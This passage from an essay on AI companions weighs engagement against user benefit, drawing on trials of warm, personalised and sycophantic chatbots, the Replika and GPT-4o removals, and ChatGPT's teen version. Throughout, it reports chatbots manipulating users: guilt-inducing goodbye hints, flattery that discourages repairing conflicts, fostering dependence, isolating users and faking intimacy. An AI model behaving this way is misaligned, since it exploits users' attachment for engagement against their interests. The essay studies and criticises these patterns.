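When anger prolongs a chat, the extra use doesn't show that people value it. Someone who types "You can't stop me" adds a message to the company's count while objecting to what the company is doing. Curiosity is a harder case because people value plenty of things that hold them through curiosity, such as detective novels, and can be glad they stayed for something they didn't exactly enjoy. But the researchers had written Jessie's hint in advance, so Jessie used the same line whether or not there was anything left to say. The extra 82 seconds show that the line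 prolongs chats, but not whether the fifteen minutes before it were worthwhile or whether people were glad to have heard what came next.

A company that tracked long-term retention might drop pleading and grabbing, because they made people much more inclined to quit. It would have no such reason to drop the hint, which prolonged conversations most. People recognised the hint as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye but were no more inclined to quit over it, so a retention test might never expose it. According to Harvard VPAL, perceiving an intent to manipulate weakens the pull of curiosity, which gives some protection to users who notice.

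These experiments have limits. The researchers paid people to talk once to a companion they had not chosen, and the answers about quitting concerned an imaginary app. Curiosity and enjoyment were also closely correlated among participants, so their effects are hard to separate statistically. The finding that the hint did not change average enjoyment is more reliable, because it comes from directly comparing randomly assigned groups.

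### Wanting more while liking it less

Fifteen minutes with Jessie is too short to show what happens as people grow attached. Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to have it again. The two usually go together, but a person with an addiction may keep pursuing something that gives less and less pleasure.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested whether this happens with AI systems that try to befriend their users. They altered Meta's Llama-3.1-70B with a steering vector, a set of numbers added to a model's internal activity to shift its behaviour in a chosen direction. Adding the vector made the model warmer and more inclined to joke, confide and claim feelings, while subtracting it made the model colder and more formal. They used this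 method instead of written instructions because users can talk a model out of its instructions.

They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to a model set at one of five strengths, from very cold to very warm. Participants talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They were also randomly assigned to discuss either personal and emotional topics or British policy, and to use a model that either did or did not remember earlier conversations.

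In the first session, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold versions on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because ratings of the warm versions had fallen and those of the cold ones had risen. Participants never found the warm versions more helpful.

Attachment showed the opposite pattern. Each week, participants rated how sad they were that the week's conversations had ended. Sadness averaged 6 points higher with the warm versions. It rose over the month in every group, but faster among people using a warm version. These people also scored 5.8 points higher on intention to seek AI companionship in future. Yet they felt less understood by the AI as the weeks passed, although they still felt more understood on average than people using the cold versions.

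Kirk and colleagues sorted participants by whether their liking and their sadness at parting had risen. For most, liking and wanting still moved together.

| | Wanting rose | Wanting did not rise |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

Liking rose for 59 percent of all participants and for 66 percent of those whose wanting rose. If a company knows only that Ruth misses its assistant more each week, it should therefore be slightly more confident that she also likes it more, but there is still roughly a one in three chance that she likes it less. Random variation in people's answers may have made the link between wanting and liking look weaker than it is.

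The researchers say people in the 23 percent group show signs of dependency. They estimate that for every 23 people who talk to a warm version instead of a cold one, one more will join this group. For people who get both warmth and emotional topics, the estimate is one in 11. These labels describe the direction of trends over four weeks and are not a diagnosis.

Warmth had no detectable effect on well-being over the month. The estimated difference in emotional health between warm and cold versions was zero, with a margin of error of 0.05 standard deviations, so a large average benefit or harm is unlikely. Warm versions improved people's mood by about 2.5 points right after a conversation, but this benefit shrank over the weeks.

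People who discussed emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. This may reflect a missed benefit more than harm. Compared with 1,506 people in a separate study who talked to the AI only once, the policy group had better emotional health after a month and the emotional group had about the same. However, people were not randomly assigned between the two studies, so other differences between the groups may explain this comparison.

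A defender of warm assistants can point out that long friendships also lose their early excitement while attachment deepens. The researchers answer that people in a healthy friendship come to feel better understood, whereas in the study that feeling declined. Some of the study's evidence does support the defender. After four weeks, people still found the warm versions more engaging than the cold ones, and the largest group of participants both liked and wanted the AI more. On the study's one behavioural measure of attachment, 44 percent of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI at the end, but on average they were no more likely to do so with a warm version than with a cold one.

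The trial does not show that people would have kept using the warm versions voluntarily, because the researchers paid them to attend. It measured wanting mainly by one statement about sadness, and most of the rise in wanting came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access. The researchers also did not randomly assign anyone to have no AI.

In the study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the heaviest users fared worst on average, so it is hard to treat heavy use as a sign that someone is doing well. But people who were already struggling may have turned to the chatbot more, and some of them might have done worse without it. Kirk and colleagues avoid this problem when they compare warm and cold versions, because they assigned participants to the versions at random. Their trial can't show whether more use is harmful, because every participant followed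 the same schedule.

If a company deciding how warm to make Ruth's assistant compared versions in the first session, warmth would look almost three times as attractive as it was after four weeks. Choosing the most engaging level of warmth would not protect users from attachment either, because engagement and attachment both peaked at a moderately warm setting. The typical model released in 2025 was already fairly close to that setting.

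### What repeated use changes

Ruth asked her assistant to remember everything she tells it. Kirk and colleagues found that memory made people see the AI as slightly more like a friend, by 3 points out of 100, although companies and critics often assume that such personalisation creates closeness. Memory had no effect on how engaging or likeable people found the AI, or on their well-being.

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) examined personalisation more directly. In this Google DeepMind trial, 992 people asked a chatbot for advice about their relationships for fifteen to twenty minutes on each of five consecutive days. For one randomly chosen group, the chatbot received summaries of their earlier conversations. For another, it received a profile based on a long survey about their lives. For the control group, it started each session with no information about the user.

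Over the five days, people in all three groups felt closer to the chatbot, judged it more competent and useful, and became more willing to follow its advice. They also said their conversations grew deeper and more intimate. Participants clearly noticed the personalisation, but it did not make them feel closer to the chatbot or find it more useful. It also did not change how much they regretted sharing information, how creepy they found the chatbot, or how many of its impossible suggestions they accepted in a test of over-reliance.

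By the researchers' count, the amount of personal information people revealed grew faster among those whose chatbot had a memory than in the control group, though they did not report being more open. They also accepted more of the chatbot's plausible suggestions. Both results come from exploratory analyses, which are more likely to turn up differences by chance.

In the first session, people in both personalised groups were less willing than the control group to take advice. The researchers suggest that a chatbot which seems to know too much too soon may put people off. But the memory group's chatbot had nothing to remember yet, so its instructions on how to personalise may have caused the reluctance instead.

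The changes that all three groups shared are weaker evidence about repeated exposure than a comparison between randomly assigned groups would be. Nobody spent the five days without a chatbot, so some of the change may have come from taking part in a study or from thinking about relationships every day. The results also leave out about one in ten of the 1,107 people who completed the first session, because they dropped out before the end. A company that surveys its long-standing users has a similar problem, because people who disliked the product have already left.

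If Ruth rates her assistant more highly after a week, she may have learned what it is good for, which would make her later opinion better informed than her first. But she may also just have become used to it. We cannot tell from the trial which explanation is right, because rising ratings of usefulness do not measure whether anyone's relationships improved.

Using an assistant may also change how people feel about the alternatives. After the five days, participants were more comfortable asking the chatbot for advice than asking friends, acquaintances or experts. According to Akbulut and colleagues, people in the control and memory groups had become less comfortable asking humans, while people in the survey group had not. The researchers suggest that a chatbot drawing on a questionnaire feels more like a machine, and so less like a replacement for a friend.

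This matters for return visits because people decide whether to return by comparing the assistant with their alternatives. If a week of advice from the assistant makes Ruth less comfortable calling a friend, she will open the app more often even if the assistant is no better than before. In the model of two selves, this would be a fall in W, the value of what she would otherwise be doing. The trial measured only how comfortable people said they were over a few days, so it shows only that this could happen.

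### Choosing between models without knowing which is which

The results so far, which suggest that personalisation may do little for people, concern memory and profiles. A company can also personalise a model by training it on a user's own ratings. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people prefer models tuned to them this way.

They invited back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated AI replies two years earlier. Each person talked to four Llama models side by side, without knowing which was which:

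- a generic model;
- a model trained on the ratings of everyone in the earlier study;
- a model trained on the same ratings that also learned each individual's tastes;
- a generic model, much larger for some people than for others, given a written description of the person.

After seeing one reply from each of four models, people chose the individually tuned model 31.8 percent of the time, the one trained on everyone's ratings 28.5 percent, the generic one 22 percent, and the one with a written description 17.7 percent. If people had chosen at random, they would have picked each model 25 percent of the time.

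The order was the same after longer conversations. On a 100-point scale, people rated the individually tuned model 5.8 points above the generic one, and the model trained on everyone's ratings 4.3 points above it. They also said they would pay 43 cents a week more for the individually tuned model than for the generic one, though nobody actually paid.

People preferred the tuned models in a blind comparison, on topics they chose and by several measures, which is evidence in favour of the companies. But most of the benefit came from learning what people in general like. Individual tuning added only about 1.5 points, so a company can't assume that people value its product because it is personalised to them.

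*PRISM-X* also compares people's stated preferences with their behaviour. The researchers recorded which model each person spoke to first after the opening replies, and how much they wrote to each one. The favourite suggested by this behaviour matched the person's stated favourite only about 30 to 39 percent of the time, compared with the 25 percent expected from two random choices among four models. By contrast, people's ratings and the amounts they said they would pay agreed 72 percent of the time.

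People clearly preferred the model trained on everyone's ratings to the generic one, but they wrote no more to it. A company that judged these models by how much people wrote would have missed the improvement. Engagement can therefore understate a product's value as well as overstate it.

The researchers then asked what made the tuned models more attractive. An AI grader scored the replies for several traits, and the researchers compared these scores with people's ratings, adjusting for length because people tended to prefer longer replies. Specific, concrete advice was the best predictor of a high rating. Each extra point for specificity, on a ten-point scale, was associated with a rating almost 5 points higher, compared with about 2 points for sycophancy and about 1 point for relationship-seeking friendliness. People were mostly rewarding something useful, but training on their preferences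 increased all three traits, so they also got more flattery.

The experiment took less than an hour on average, so it can't show whether these preferences would last, but there is some evidence that people's broader views do. When participants saw the descriptions of good AI behaviour that they had written two years earlier, 92 percent agreed that these still reflected their preferences. Most had started using AI more often in the meantime, so greater use had not overturned what they said they wanted.

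### Trusting advice that flatters

A preference for flattery matters mainly if flattery affects more than how pleasant a conversation feels. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng and colleagues examined whether it also affects how people treat others by comparing people who received sycophantic advice about a conflict with people who received non-sycophantic advice.

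Sycophantic advice made people less willing to repair the conflict. Yet in two of the studies, people who received it rated the responses higher in quality, trusted the AI more and said they were more likely to return, which are the measures a company would normally watch. The effect appeared across a broad population, not only among people who might seem especially vulnerable.

An exploratory analysis suggests how this happens. The sycophantic responses were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. If Ruth asks about a quarrel with her sister and the assistant discusses only Ruth's feelings, she may rightly find the reply kind and relevant. But she cannot easily notice that it left out her sister's side, because she has no other reply to compare it with. Her sister is also worse off, but nobody asks her to rate the advice.

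Becoming less willing to make peace is not always harmful, because some people apologise too readily and some conflicts are with people it would be wiser to avoid. The results also describe what people intended to do about the conflict and about using the AI again, not what they did. To find out whether the advice was bad for someone, researchers would have to judge the conflict and follow what happened.

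Akbulut and colleagues cite an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people rarely adopted an AI's moral advice when the AI justified it badly. But flattering advice may come with a good justification when the assistant has heard only the user's account of a quarrel. Akbulut and colleagues also cite work by Ibrahim and colleagues, who found that repeated exposure to sycophantic advice can affect how satisfied people are with their social lives.

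People can also get flattery along with something else they asked for. When Kirk and colleagues tested their steered model on standard measures of sycophancy, its score rose from 37 percent at the coldest setting to 89 percent at the warmest. These settings were more extreme than the ones they used with participants in the month-long trial. Still, if Ruth asks only for warmth, she may also get a less honest adviser, and her continued use would not show that she wanted one.

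### What to measure besides use

Each of these studies suggests a way to check what a company infers from its records. Suppose the company can see how Ruth uses her assistant and wants to know what she gets out of it.

| What the company observes | What this supports | What else the company should measure |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth keeps chatting after a goodbye | Something in the reply held her attention | Whether people who stay think it was worth it, and how many stay after a neutral reply |
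| She misses the assistant more each week | She would find it harder to give up | Whether she likes it more too, and how people fare with a randomly assigned cooler version |
| She returns every evening | She expects a visit to be better than her alternatives | What limits she would set in advance, and whether she still turns to other people |
| She rates its advice highly | The advice pleased or convinced her | Whether independent judges find it sound, and what happened after she followed it |
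| She prefers a version tuned to her | It suits her better in a direct comparison | Whether she still prefers it months later, and whether specificity or flattery explains why |

Large companies could afford most of these measurements. The largest effect on well-being that platforms have usually found when they changed a feed is about 0.05 standard deviations. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of that size, a company would need questionnaires from roughly 6,300 people in each of two groups. Chai tested its reward models on larger groups. If only one person in ten replied, a company would have to ask about 63,000 people per group, still a tiny share of ChatGPT's users. Missing replies would be a greater problem than cost, because people who have quit or are doing badly may be the least likely to answer.

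Some people may find such questions intrusive, and a company that asks about well-being collects sensitive information. But participants in *PRISM-X* found personalisation more acceptable when it relied on people's own ratings and stated preferences (74 on a 100-point scale) than when it inferred what people want from things like chat history or psychological traits (53).

Even a good experiment measures an average effect, and Ruth may differ from the average. The company could let her try a month with unprompted messages and a month without them, then show her a record of both and ask which she would like to keep. The novelty of the first month or missing the messages in the second might affect her answer, but she would be comparing two options she had tried. If she chose the messages and kept answering them, her replies would be much better evidence that she values them than the same number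 of replies is today.

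## Do restrictions respect users more?

Suppose the company gives Ruth a month with unprompted messages and a month without, and its researchers conclude that the messages did her no good. She has seen the same record and wants to keep the messages. If the company switched them off anyway, it would need to explain why its judgement about her evenings should count for more than hers.

### The case for letting adults decide

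John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) against interfering in people's purely personal matters. He accepted that people make mistakes about their own interests, but thought they care about those interests more than anyone else does and know far more about their own feelings and circumstances. Outsiders have to rely on general presumptions, which may be wrong, or may be right in general but wrong about the person concerned. Mill thought outsiders would therefore probably interfere badly.

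This is harder to refute than Zuckerberg's claim that users are usually right, because it holds even if users are often wrong, as long as companies are wrong more often. But usage records are also weak evidence for restrictions. If a company can't tell from its logs that Ruth benefits from her evenings with the assistant, it can't tell from them that the evenings are bad for her. Randomised trials are better evidence, but an average effect close to zero, as in Kirk and colleagues' trial of warm models, could hide gains for some people and losses for others.

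AI companies also have particular weaknesses as judges of a good life. They know about a user mainly from what the user types. They write one policy for hundreds of millions of people who disagree about sex, solitude and friendship. Ruth also cannot argue with a policy as she could with a worried friend.

Overruling a competent adult can insult her even when it does her good. A company that refuses Ruth for her own sake treats her as unable to manage her evenings, even though it trusts her to sign a contract and pay every month. If it refuses everyone because a few people are vulnerable, it insults the rest by treating them as vulnerable too.

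Critics may also judge AI relationships by a standard that human ones don't meet. Coast Reporter's *More people are considering AI lovers and we shouldn't judge* points out that distress in human relationships is strongly associated with mental illness, and that someone close to a chatbot may have other close relationships.

Mill, however, was writing about the power of the state and public opinion, and a company that declines to sell a feature leaves Ruth free to look for it elsewhere. His argument also depends on her knowing her own situation, so it doesn't justify hiding what triggers the messages.

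### Fifteen minutes of company

The case for permissiveness is stronger if people benefit from the products that critics would restrict. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) tested whether talking to an AI companion makes people less lonely. They randomly assigned American online workers to spend fifteen minutes talking to a chatbot, talking to another participant, watching YouTube or doing nothing. Another group talked to a chatbot that posed as a person, and they analysed only the people in this group who believed it. All participants answered a short loneliness questionnaire before and after.

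| Activity | People analysed | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Chatbot posing as a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 |
| Another participant | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

The chatbot reduced loneliness by about as much as another person did, while the small drop after YouTube could have been due to chance. The other person was a stranger typing in a chat window, so the result doesn't show that a chatbot is as good as a friend. The groups were also too small to rule out a modest difference between the chatbot and the stranger. The researchers excluded 305 of their 601 recruits, mostly because of a confusing question about the order of the survey, but report that the results held when they included them.

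Participants expected less relief than they got. On a 100-point measure of loneliness and disconnection, people about to talk to the chatbot predicted a score of 44 and later reported 34. This is some evidence against Mill's view that people know their own feelings best, but their error would have led them to use the chatbot too little. People who favour restrictions usually worry that users will overestimate the benefits and use chatbots too much.

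In another of the experiments, people talked to an AI companion daily for a week, which reduced their loneliness throughout. The effect over months is less clear, and the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues can't settle this because everyone in it talked to an AI.

### When Replika removed erotic role-play

On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. Replika's parent company, Luka, had twenty days to comply or face a fine of up to €20 million or 4 percent of its worldwide revenue. Luka strengthened its age checks and, without warning users, removed erotic role-play worldwide, so companions that had flirted back now replied "let's change the subject".

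De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) used software to classify the tone of 12,793 posts made in January and February on Reddit forums about Replika, as reported in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*. Users wrote about 24 positive and 23 negative posts a day before the removal, and about 60 positive and 141 negative posts a day afterwards. The share of negative posts rose by 11 percentage points and stayed high for nearly a month, with no similar rise in the same weeks of 2022. Many posts expressed sadness and fear, and moderators added links to suicide prevention hotlines.

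The researchers also surveyed 101 users recruited on Reddit, who said they felt closer to their Replika than to a close friend, but not closer than to a close family member. Another 120 users rated, on a 100-point scale, how much they would mourn various losses. The average ratings were 64 for their Replika, 75 for a pet and 47 for a favourite brand.

The timing and the comparison with 2022 make it hard to doubt that the removal caused the outcry, although people who post on fan forums are probably more attached than most users, and software that detects sad language does not diagnose anyone. *When AI Companions Disappear* (2026), a study of similar losses during a change in China's AI regulation, describes how some Replika users felt that their companion was no longer the same being, even though the app and their accounts still worked.

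The episode shows that a restriction can itself do harm, especially to people who already rely on the feature. Their grief at losing it doesn't show that having it was good, since people also suffer when they stop smoking. In March, Luka restored the old behaviour for everyone who had joined before 1 February. A company can thus stop offering a feature to new users without taking it away from people who have built part of their lives around it.

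### The fight over GPT-4o

OpenAI faced a larger protest in August 2025, when it made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. OpenAI had withdrawn an April update to GPT-4o because it flattered users, but many people liked the ordinary version and complained under the hashtag #Keep4o. Within days, Altman announced that paying users could have it back. According to *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), he added that OpenAI would watch how many people used it before deciding when to retire it.

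*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts with the hashtag from 6 to 14 August. About 27 percent expressed attachment to GPT-4o, for example by describing it as a friend. About 13 percent described depending on it for work. The owner of one creative business, for example, had used the model as a partner and lost it without notice. Some posts expressed both attachment and dependence, but most expressed neither.

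The protesters also objected to how OpenAI had made the change. "I want to be able to pick who I talk to", one wrote. Another compared the company to a "tyrant parent" who snatches away a child's plate and claims to know what the child wants. These objections echo Mill's argument and the complaint about insult. Lai concludes that the loss of choice helped to turn private grievances into a campaign about rights. The evidence is a correlation between kinds of wording, but some correlation was likely anyway, because complaining about losing a choice is already close to claiming a right to choose.

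The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they are weak evidence of how common these views were. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) examined a later and much larger collection of about 57,000 posts. It classified 15 percent as mainly about experiences with GPT-4o, 11 percent as about the campaign itself and 10 percent as about users' rights and the governance of AI.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced in *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* (2026) that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said it had brought the model back because some subscribers needed time to adapt and preferred its warmth. It added that newer models now had settings for warmth and enthusiasm, and that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Business and education customers could keep using it in custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, but subscribers who had confided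 in it had two weeks' notice.

Quiroz-Gutierrez estimates that 0.1 percent could mean about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. ChatGPT had about 910 million weekly users around that time, so the true number may have been several times higher. The percentage may also make GPT-4o look less popular than it was among people who could choose it. If OpenAI counted all its users, and one in twenty of them paid, 0.1 percent of users would be 2 percent of subscribers. That is still a small minority, and OpenAI argued that retiring old models let it concentrate on the ones most people use.

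### Does attachment weaken a user's claim?

Some researchers see the protest as a sign that users' attachment may itself be a safety problem. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) warns that once many people are attached to a system, they may resist both updates and regulation, so governments may be able to control its behaviour only before the attachment spreads.

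The protesters made two claims, and attachment affects them differently. One was that GPT-4o was good for them. Their attachment is some reason for caution about this claim, because a model that often agreed with people may have influenced their opinion of it. But it is not a reason to ignore them. Someone who reports that she finished a degree or started seeing friends again with the model's help is describing events that other people can check.

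They also claimed that losing GPT-4o would hurt them. Their attachment strengthens this claim, since without it they would have lost little. Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, thinks that some users could grieve as they would for a friend, and that socially isolated or neurodivergent people may have benefited from practising conversation with the model.

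A company should listen to users who are attached to its product without promising them the outcome they want. Disregarding them because of their attachment would let it dismiss the users its product had affected most, and it could protect any product from criticism by making people love it if those people had a veto. Both results seem wrong. The company can consult attached users before it decides, give them long notice, let them take their records with them and find out which features they would miss most. OpenAI did some of this before February, when it added settings for warmth, but very little in August. Because it had helped create the attachment, it has a stronger duty to the people a sudden change would hurt.

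### Restrictions that pay

Companies often present restrictions as care for users, but restrictions can also serve the company. Italy's order applied to Italians and cited concern for minors, yet Luka removed erotic role-play for adults in every country. The risk of a fine is enough to explain why Luka acted quickly. When it later restored the feature to existing users, it also placated customers who were asking for refunds. We can't infer much from either decision about whether erotic role-play was good for anyone.

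Lawsuits create similar pressure. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had validated his thoughts of self-harm. The next month, OpenAI announced that it would automatically identify teenagers and restrict ChatGPT's responses to them. These safeguards may be justified, and they also reduce the risk of further lawsuits. Courts and newspapers can hold a company responsible for harm it allowed, but people who would have benefited from a feature it never released cannot sue over the loss. A cautious company will therefore tend to forbid too much in areas where lawsuits are likely.

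Investors, advertisers and app stores also give companies reasons to restrict what their AI does. OpenAI's investors questioned whether the adult mode was worth the risk to the company's reputation. OpenAI keeps adverts out of conversations about sensitive topics such as mental health, so when a free user talks about despair, the company pays for the replies and can't sell adverts beside them. Apps in Apple's and Google's stores have to follow the stores' rules on sexual content or risk removal.

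A company can profit from permissiveness and restriction at the same time. It could ban erotica because it worries investors, and keep the warm voice and unprompted messages because they bring people back. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Friend or Tool?* (2025) observes that friendliness drives engagement and revenue for chatbots, as it does on social media. Ruth has no more reason to trust a company that restricts only what threatens its reputation than one that permits only what raises retention.

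### Checking the choice instead of overruling it

Soft paternalism, which only checks that a choice is informed and voluntary, is a middle course between granting Ruth's request without comment and refusing it. Someone who warns Mill's traveller about the damaged bridge does not overrule him, because he wants to cross and does not want to fall into the river.

This answers much of the case against paternalism. Mill would trust Ruth's judgement because she knows her own circumstances, but she doesn't know how the company times its messages unless somebody tells her. Telling her a fact she would want to know doesn't insult her. The company only has to find out whether she has decided for herself what a good evening is; it doesn't have to decide for her.

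For Ruth's check, the assistant could tell her what triggers a message, how the company gains when she replies, and what trials have found about attachment and loneliness. If she asked for the messages in the middle of a crisis, it would leave them off, ask again a few days later, and turn them on if she still wanted them.

Accurate information does not always lead people to use a product less. Participants in the loneliness experiment underestimated how much the chatbot would help, so a more accurate forecast might have made some of them more willing to use it.

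One difficulty with this approach is that a critic can define "voluntary" so strictly that nobody's choice qualifies. If loneliness or attachment is enough to make Ruth's choice involuntary, the check becomes a refusal. One defence is to require more care when the possible harm is greater and harder to reverse. Ruth can turn off a nightly message tomorrow, so a short explanation should be enough. Someone who asks an assistant to help her stop taking medication should face a much more serious inquiry.

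Attachment also takes time to develop. Ruth can understand every fact on the first evening and still be unable to foresee how she will feel after six months, so consenting once at the start covers less than it seems to. Asking her again helps, although by then losing the assistant would be harder for her, and asking too often would be a nuisance.

Whoever designs the check can also skew its result. A company that profits when users continue can write a warning they dismiss with one tap, while a company that fears lawsuits can write one so alarming that few people continue. Soft paternalism sets a good standard for restrictions, but it can't guarantee that a company with a stake in the result will apply it honestly.

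### Age as a dividing line

A soft paternalist can explain why Mill excluded children from his harm principle. Adults are usually competent to make choices about their own lives, so anyone who wants to interfere has to show that something is wrong with a particular choice. Parents and teachers don't have to show this each time they overrule a child. OpenAI relied on the same distinction when it said that ChatGPT should respond differently to a fifteen-year-old than to an adult, according to HealthDay's *OpenAI Launches Teen-Safe ChatGPT With Parental Controls* (2025).

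On 18 August 2026, OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for people aged 13 to 17. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the chatbot should not use romantic language with them, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. It reminds them to take breaks and steers them towards working through their homework. Parents who link their account can set quiet hours and receive alerts about some dangerous conversations.

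That day, the technology columnist Mike Elgan called the launch an admission of guilt. In *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* (2026), he argues that OpenAI knows which features cause addiction and attachment and how to turn them off, but leaves them on for adults because they are profitable. In KJZZ's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026), Mitch Prinstein, a psychologist at the University of North Carolina, made a similar but milder point about humanlike language in chatbots, which he said was "not OK for kids, probably not for adults as well".

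Elgan's conclusion doesn't follow from the existence of a stricter version. Governments stop shops from selling alcohol to teenagers without conceding that adults should never drink. If Ruth and a fifteen-year-old want the same romantic story, OpenAI can write it for Ruth and refuse the fifteen-year-old without contradicting itself.

Elgan's argument about dependence is stronger. An adult may ask for romance, but few people ask an assistant to make them dependent on it, so respect for adult choice is a poor defence of a chatbot that encourages dependence. An explicit rule against encouraging dependence in teenagers therefore raises the question of what OpenAI requires for adults. The rule alone does not show that the adult version encourages dependence, and Elgan cites OpenAI's earlier warnings about attachment rather than a comparison of how the two versions behave.

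Tests of the teen version also cast doubt on his claim that OpenAI knows how to turn the harmful features off. Common Sense Media ran more than 4,000 prompts on ChatGPT, about half before the launch and half after it. Its report, *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), rates ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18. ChatGPT did refuse explicit sexual role-play, and its replies became about half as long, which makes them easier to read in a crisis. But it still talked like a friend. KJZZ reports that when testers wrote that their other friends thought they talked to it too much, it replied sympathetically and added, "You don't have to stop talking to me".

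Other protections were also unreliable:

- After the launch, ChatGPT missed more than a quarter of the cases in which psychiatrists had decided beforehand that a teenager needed a referral to crisis help.
- Testers discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, for up to an hour, and no parent received an alert.
- Teenagers could escape study hours by deleting a short prefix from a message. With study mode off, ChatGPT completed all 80 of the homework assignments that testers gave it, compared with about 80 percent before the launch.
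- Test accounts registered to adults never switched to the teen version, even when the tester claimed to be 13.

OpenAI objects that alerts begin only about three hours after a parent and a teenager link their accounts. Common Sense Media found that some of its accounts had passed that point and others had not, so the complete absence of alerts is weaker evidence of failure than it first appears. The two rounds of testing also took place weeks apart, and OpenAI may have changed the model in between, so the teen settings may not explain all the differences. Still, several of the failures don't depend on comparing the two rounds.

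Like the adult mode, the teen version depends on accurate age prediction. In Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*, a director at Common Sense Media complains that OpenAI has not published how often its age estimates are wrong.

Some of the teen features would not restrict adults if OpenAI made them optional. Ruth wanted no messages after ten and a hard stop after half an hour. OpenAI has already built quiet hours for teenagers, so it could hardly claim that they are too difficult to provide to adults who ask for them.

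## How can respect for autonomy be told apart from permissiveness that pays?

A company might give Ruth quiet hours because she asked for them, or because they cost little and look good in an announcement. It might send her evening messages because she wants them, or because messages bring users back. The feature is the same either way, so the evidence of motive has to come from how the company treats unprofitable requests and from whether Ruth understands the feature, can turn it off and would endorse it on reflection.

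Six tests can help:

- Symmetry: does the company honour requests that reduce use as readily as those that increase it?
- Endorsement: do users approve of their use when someone asks them later?
- Disclosure: would the influence still work if the company explained it?
- Exit: how easily can a user leave?
- Defaults: who chose the setting?
- Metrics: which measure wins when use and benefit conflict?

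The endorsement, exit and defaults tests follow published proposals fairly closely. The disclosure test is inferred from a philosophical account of manipulation, and the symmetry and metrics tests are inferred from the charge that revenue explains where a company is permissive. Because motive and effect can differ, a company may pass some tests and fail others.

### Two catalogues of harmful designs

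*Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026), a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American nonprofit, lists 37 designs worth checking. It takes them from dark patterns already identified on websites, in games and on social media, keeping those that could apply to chatbots, and sorts them into five areas: data and memory, misleading information, engagement, emotional connection, and spending. The report counts a pattern whether or not anyone intended it, because a chatbot's wording comes from a statistical model as well as from a designer's decisions. Finding one of these patterns is therefore weak evidence of motive.

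In *Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns*, Hiniker, Chen and colleagues study designs that exploit people's impulse to build and look after relationships, so that people serve the product's interests instead of their own. They drew on interviews, diaries and chat logs from people in romantic relationships with AI, the complete ChatGPT histories of 85 teenagers and young adults, and a researcher's conversations with Character.ai personas. They describe chatbots that start quarrels, isolate users from other people, fake intimacy, coax users to keep interacting, ask to be cared for, validate users too much, and make them doubt their own judgement.

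The paper suggests how each pattern could make money. One user reported that arguing with a chatbot quickly used up the free allowance, after which continuing cost money. Most of the other commercial motives are conjectures, and the paper doesn't estimate how common each pattern is.

A catalogue of manipulative patterns can also flag good service. When Joshi and colleagues asked ChatGPT and Claude about furniture, both asked for the room's dimensions and the budget. The researchers class this as a pattern that gets people to share more than they intended, though they acknowledge that such questions can be helpful, and an interior designer would ask the same ones. Their catalogue also includes patterns that nobody has yet observed in chatbots, such as making people pay to keep memories they already have. They want companies to avoid some patterns, including playing on users' emotions, but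 accept that users may want others, and judging those requires knowing more than that they are present.

### Symmetry

A company often learns of a user's second-order desire, meaning a desire about their own desires, when the user asks to use the product less. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of handing a cigarette to someone who wants one now but also wants to stop smoking. A company that respects the smoker's choices would honour a request for no more cigarettes as quickly as a request for one.

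To apply the test, an auditor can compare opposite requests that use the same control, such as longer and shorter replies, or remembering and forgetting. For each request, the auditor needs to know how often the company grants it, how many steps it takes and whether the change lasts. An assistant that agrees to shorter replies but returns to long ones the next day has not granted the request.

Joshi and colleagues give two examples of asymmetry in ChatGPT. In its break reminder, the button to keep chatting is large and black, while the option to leave is plain text that doesn't say it ends the conversation. They also cite a researcher who lost two years of academic work because ChatGPT deleted the chat history when the researcher turned off the option that let OpenAI use their data. Outside AI, the American privacy organisation EPIC (2026) reports that many large platforms, data brokers and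 dating apps use manipulative designs to make it harder to opt out of data collection or sale, even though 21 states give people a legal right to opt out of the sale and sharing of personal data.

A company can game the test by responding to requests for reduced use with ineffective controls, such as a time limit that users can dismiss with one tap. The auditor should therefore check whether people use the product less after asking to cut back.

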